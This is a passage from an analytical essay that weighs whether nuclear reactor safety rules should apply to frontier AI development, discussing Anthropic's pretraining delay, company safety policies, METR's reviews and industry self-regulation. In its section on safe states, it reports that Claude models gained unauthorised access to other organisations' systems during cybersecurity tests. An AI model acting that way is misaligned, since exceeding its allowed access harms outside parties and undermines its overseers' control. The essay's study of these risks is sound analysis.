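Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on more capable models, many of them to alignment. Anthropic made these sacrifices 11 days after its stock market debut, which raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It could therefore afford the delay, but it also had new shareholders to answer to.

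The conditions for starting pretraining are much less clear. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei would extend the delay if necessary. But Amodei's announcement gave a date and two broad aims, with no test that the company had to pass. If pretraining starts in January, outsiders won't be able to tell whether Anthropic met its higher standard or only waited out the six weeks.

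One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining other models and be using the time for their later training stages, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that somebody inside the company would expose such a trick. The reassignment of 100 people is harder to explain this way, but the public knows about that from Amodei too.

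### The decisions against the five parts

| Part of the rule | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4o | Astra | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty is enough to act | Yes | No, the launch went ahead despite misgivings | Yes, though there had also been an incident | Yes |
| There is a safe state | Extra safeguards, with the model in use | The previous version, restored in about a day | Riskier work paused, other work continued | Pretraining not started |
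| Those who want to proceed bear the burden of proof | Yes, if they want weaker safeguards | No, but promised afterwards | Yes | Apparently, but with no published test |
| Prudent choices come before allowable ones | Unclear, since policy already required the safeguards | No | Partly, since policy required some of the measures | Yes, the delay was voluntary |
| People on duty can stop the work | Did not arise | Testers gave opinions and others decided | Yes, after the most serious alerts | Did not arise |

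The operator's authority is the part of the rule that appears least often in AI decisions. It arises in the Astra case because training runs go on day and night and somebody has to watch them. Releases and new training runs are planned, so executives have weeks to decide. Caution is also least expensive at that stage, as it was for Davis-Besse's managers during the 2000 refuelling. Anthropic, for example, delayed a run that it had not yet begun.

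### What the written policies allow

A company that pauses once is not bound to pause again, so its written commitments matter. By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's policy had been among the strictest. From 2023 it committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to keep them safe. One purpose of such commitments was to make companies hurry to meet the standards they had announced, because falling short would embarrass them.

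In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause and gave several reasons. Tests had often been too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had been slow to regulate. Some of the strongest security measures might be impossible for one company alone. Above all, Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models. The company kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

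If one accepts the nuclear rule, ambiguous test results are a poor reason to drop the commitment, because the rule exists for cases where people can't tell how much danger they are in. In May 2025, Anthropic had treated the same kind of ambiguity as a reason for stronger safeguards. The argument about competitors is more serious because Anthropic was asking whether the world would be safer if it stopped, which DM.2 doesn't address. A rival's carelessness still doesn't show that Anthropic's own model is safe.

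Other clauses let a company relax its safeguards because of what a rival does. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company may change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how it would meet new laws in California and the European Union. It still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but by August it was rewriting that document.

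Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken positions similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 already included a similar exception, on the grounds that if a rival had created a serious risk, Anthropic would add little to it by lowering its own safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Nuclear operators have no such exception, so the owner of Davis-Besse could not have justified its corroded reactor head by pointing to a worse one at another plant.

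Both companies' leaders now want rules that would bind everyone. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This puts the burden of proof on the case for stopping AI development as a whole. But according to Ortutay, he also proposes blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, which would put the burden on the case for proceeding with those models.

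On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, offered a starting point for shared safety standards. One of its two principles, as quoted by Downes (2026), is that progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Downes, who writes about technology and education, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That dismissal is too harsh on this principle, which puts the burden of proof where DM.2 does. But "sufficient" needs a definition, and somebody other than the developer has to apply it.

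## Whether the rule transfers to AI

Conservative decision-making suits a reactor control room partly because of facts about reactors and the companies that run them. Anyone who wants AI companies to adopt it needs five premises:

1. A safe state exists, and people know how to reach it.
2. Stopping reduces the hazard.
3. People who want to proceed can show that it is safe to do so.
4. The cost of waiting is acceptable.
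5. Somebody protects the person who says stop, and somebody checks the people who want to carry on.

### Two kinds of nuclear analogy

Some critics reject any comparison between AI and nuclear technology, mostly with weapons in mind. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI and collected the usual objections: AI has uses across the economy, while a bomb is only a weapon; software is harder to detect than uranium; private companies lead the work on AI; and no event has persuaded governments of its danger as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, adds that a nuclear weapon does harm directly, whereas an AI model may do harm later, through people who misuse it.

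These are good reasons to doubt that a treaty on AI would look like a treaty on warheads, but they have little bearing on how a company should act when it doesn't know what its own model can do. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) find the parallel between AI and nuclear proliferation largely unfounded, yet they want AI systems to meet risk limits like those reactors must meet.

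Researchers who compare AI with power plants mention different difficulties: models are opaque, their safety goals can be ambiguous, and developers hold sensitive information that a regulator would need. Most of these researchers still recommend adapting nuclear oversight to AI, and Hatz calls this part of the literature quite optimistic. She may have found it so partly because she left out works that made no recommendations for AI.

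### A safe state

Even a shut-down reactor needs constant cooling. A training run that has not started is safer, because there is no new model to steal, misuse or lose control of. Anthropic had this advantage when it postponed its pretraining run in November. A company that pauses a run halfway through has to keep protecting the weights of a partly trained model, much as an operator has to keep cooling a shut-down reactor.

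A developer can also withdraw a model that runs only on servers it controls, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, though this doesn't undo any harm the model has already caused.

A model kept inside the company can still put other organisations at risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

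Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that some kinds of misalignment are more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use of a model than through customers' use. So holding back a release while staff use the model for research all day is something like keeping a reactor running but no longer selling its power.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no safe state to return to, because people can copy the weights, run them on their own computers and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall them. According to Hatz, this has no direct nuclear parallel. This difference doesn't refute the first premise, but it means that developers can only apply the rule before publication. Publishing weights should therefore require much stronger evidence than offering a model that the developer can withdraw the next day.

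### Whether stopping helps

Shutting down Davis-Besse didn't make any other reactor more dangerous, but an AI company that stops may lose customers and staff to a rival that continues. It also has little time to spare, because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage from Amodei that StanislavKrym quotes.

People often state this objection too simply, as the claim that somebody else will build the model anyway. If two developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.98², or just under 4%. If one stops and the other carries on as before, the chance falls to 2%. Stopping makes things worse only if it roughly doubles the other developer's risk. The objector therefore has to argue either that the rival would become far more reckless or that the careful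 company does some good by staying ahead.

Amodei makes the second argument in his November essay. He writes that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, competitors copy it to avoid losing recruits, and that the effect is stronger when Anthropic leads. He relies largely on his own experience of hiring, and he concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development without stopping it. He recalls that proposals for a pause made little sense to him in 2023, because the models were so weak that studying them for alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can now learn a great deal from the models they have, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He rejects a full stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states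 to build powerful AI first.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to go further. Its response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, and then hard negotiation with China over an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Much of this disagreement is about time. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead is much shorter than that, so a slowdown in one country would end before the work was done.

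An international deal would need verification, and the objections to weapons analogies do matter here because software is hard to inspect. Hatz cites Baker's argument that verification could become as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. This is encouraging, but rivals have not yet tried the approach with each other.

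The AI Futures Project also estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because research continues while the pretraining run is on hold. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. If it did this throughout the coming period of rapid progress, the group expects full automation of AI research to arrive about 2 weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests for legislation, would postpone the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

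Anthropic's stated purpose for the delay was to improve security and alignment. The delay could do that even if slowing the race by 2 to 3 days is close to nothing. Similarly, a plant that shuts down for repairs is safer afterwards if the repairs are good, however soon it restarts. The estimate does not show whether six weeks is long enough to fix anything important.

### Showing that a model is safe

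Nuclear engineers know a good deal about how reactors fail and can compare the risk with agreed limits. Khlaaf and Myers West trace this approach to Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial reactors. For nuclear power he recommended an upper bound of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Starr also held that in a democracy engineers should measure the risk and leave society to decide how much of it to accept.

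Nobody has agreed on such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and AI safety organisations have set their own standards instead, and that they justify lax ones by invoking an arms race and existential risk. This criticism fits military AI, the main subject of their paper, better than it fits Wasil and colleagues, who cite catastrophic risks as a reason for limits as strict as 1 in 100,000. But Khlaaf and Myers West are right that the companies building the models shouldn't also decide how much risk everyone else bears.

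Agreed limits would be of little use unless someone could measure a model against them, and the 300 clean trials showed that even a perfect test record can establish little. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form.

Anthropic's August report was a serious attempt to show that its models posed little risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July, but mainly because those models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and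 were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and based entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it didn't remove anything.

Arguing that an AI model is safe because its abilities are limited is like calling a reactor safe because it is running at low power. The argument may be correct, but it gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that dangerous abilities or tendencies appear suddenly as models grow, and that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

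A second review, for which METR saw extensive private data, followed two weeks later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Even experts who have seen the private data may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, whereas anyone could look up whether the leakage at Davis-Besse was above 1 gallon a minute.

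Safety cases, which the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965, are one way to organise such evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI researchers for borrowing the name but leaving out much of the method. An established safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. In the AI versions, developers mostly argue, once a model is finished, that they looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only one piece of the evidence. They would want an AI developer to consider, for example, whether to change pretraining to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

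Their criticism is persuasive, and OpenAI's new requirement for a safety argument before a frontier reinforcement learning run partly addresses it. Starting earlier doesn't solve the whole problem, though, because nobody can yet calculate how a training decision will affect a model's goals the way an engine designer can calculate how a blade will behave under stress.

A supporter of the nuclear rule can answer that if nobody can show that a model is safe, the developer should wait. That is consistent, but INPO wrote the rule for plants that can usually meet it. Where nobody can meet it, the rule amounts to a ban until the science improves. The AI Futures Project accepts something close to that, since it wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. But it doesn't think safety cases are the right way to pace AI at present. It prefers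 caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which a regulator can at least measure.

### The cost of waiting

When a reactor shuts down, the utility can buy electricity elsewhere, but delaying AI might delay cures that have no substitute. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

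About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, delaying it by a year would result in roughly 6 million more deaths, or half a million for each month. On that assumption, advocates of caution who treat delay as harmless are ignoring more deaths than most wars cause.

The usual reply is that people can recover from a delay but may not recover from a catastrophe. A catastrophe that killed all of the roughly 8 billion people alive would cause as many deaths as 1,300 years of delay at that rate. On these figures, a year's delay is justified if it lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.075 percentage points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, while counting the other disasters that AI might prevent would weaken it. The real dispute is therefore over how much a year's delay would improve safety,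 and it would improve safety very little if nobody did useful safety work during that year.

The figures also apply to a delay of the whole field. If Anthropic's six-week delay really postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, it probably doesn't postpone the cures by much either. Customers also keep the existing models during the delay.

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that a developer who spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who fund its next models. This supports Anthropic's fear that the least careful developers would set the pace. But Thomas also gives a reason not to rely only on lawsuits after harm occurs: some of the harms that AI companies themselves warn of would be irreversible, and no company could pay for them. Even a nuclear plant's private insurance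 is smaller than the policy on a single commercial aircraft.

Irreversibility can also be an argument against waiting. If an authoritarian state used advanced AI to gain control over others, that control could be permanent too. People who fear that outcome more than an accident will reject the fourth premise, at least for a pause that only democracies observe.

### Protecting the person who says stop

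Nuclear operators have licences, inspectors and one another to back them up. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. The head of a nuclear utility has less power, because the operators on shift can shut the reactor down.

AI companies could supply some of this pressure themselves. In October 2026, Bhardwaj argued in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that the largest companies are hostages of one another. If one pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow. Bhardwaj wants the companies to regulate themselves before they lose credibility and face legal consequences, and offers the nuclear industry as a model.

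The utilities that founded INPO reasoned in much the same way, but cooperation was easier for them. In 1979 most were regional monopolies, so they lost little by helping one another, and they shared liability for accidents. AI companies compete for the same customers and have no shared liability pool, so after an accident at one company, its rivals might gain customers instead of paying part of the damages.

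In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford study of aviation and nuclear power, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can serve an important function in AI too. Five of their seven recommendations are for industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, and the other two are for national regulators.

Thomas would have Congress make membership compulsory for every large AI developer. He notes that INPO appeared only after regulation and insurance had failed to prevent Three Mile Island, and that no government agency supervises it. He prefers the model of FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government oversight. The Frontier Model Forum, to which every major American developer except xAI belonged in April 2026, would write the rules, and a new agency could change them. The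 forum could suspend a model that a company released without the required tests. No company would then lose business to a rival that skipped the tests, and none could stay out, as some nuclear start-ups have stayed out of INPO. The weakness is that about a dozen very powerful members would help write their own rules. To address this, Thomas would add independent directors and strong protection for whistleblowers.

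The US government has so far chosen a looser approach. In September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Steinbock (2026) objects in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* that the accord has no effective means of enforcement.

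Inside a company, an employee needs more than permission to speak out. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns that managers cannot install a safety culture like an operating system. A good culture may let a junior pilot overrule a senior one, but the decision will hold only if the organisation has already agreed to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, engineers warned repeatedly against launching in the cold, but their managers launched anyway. The paper also cites experiments in which appointed devil's advocates had limited effect when their colleagues saw the dissent as a formality. The dissenting reports that OpenAI plans could also have limited effect, because their author has no veto.

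Outside evaluators don't depend on the company for promotion, so they may find it easier to object. Since October, six people from METR have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal tools as the company's own risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, a clear improvement on the terms of METR's first review. Amodei describes the evaluators' job as checking that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess alignment. He doesn't mention any power to stop a dangerous training run, though they can warn the public about one.
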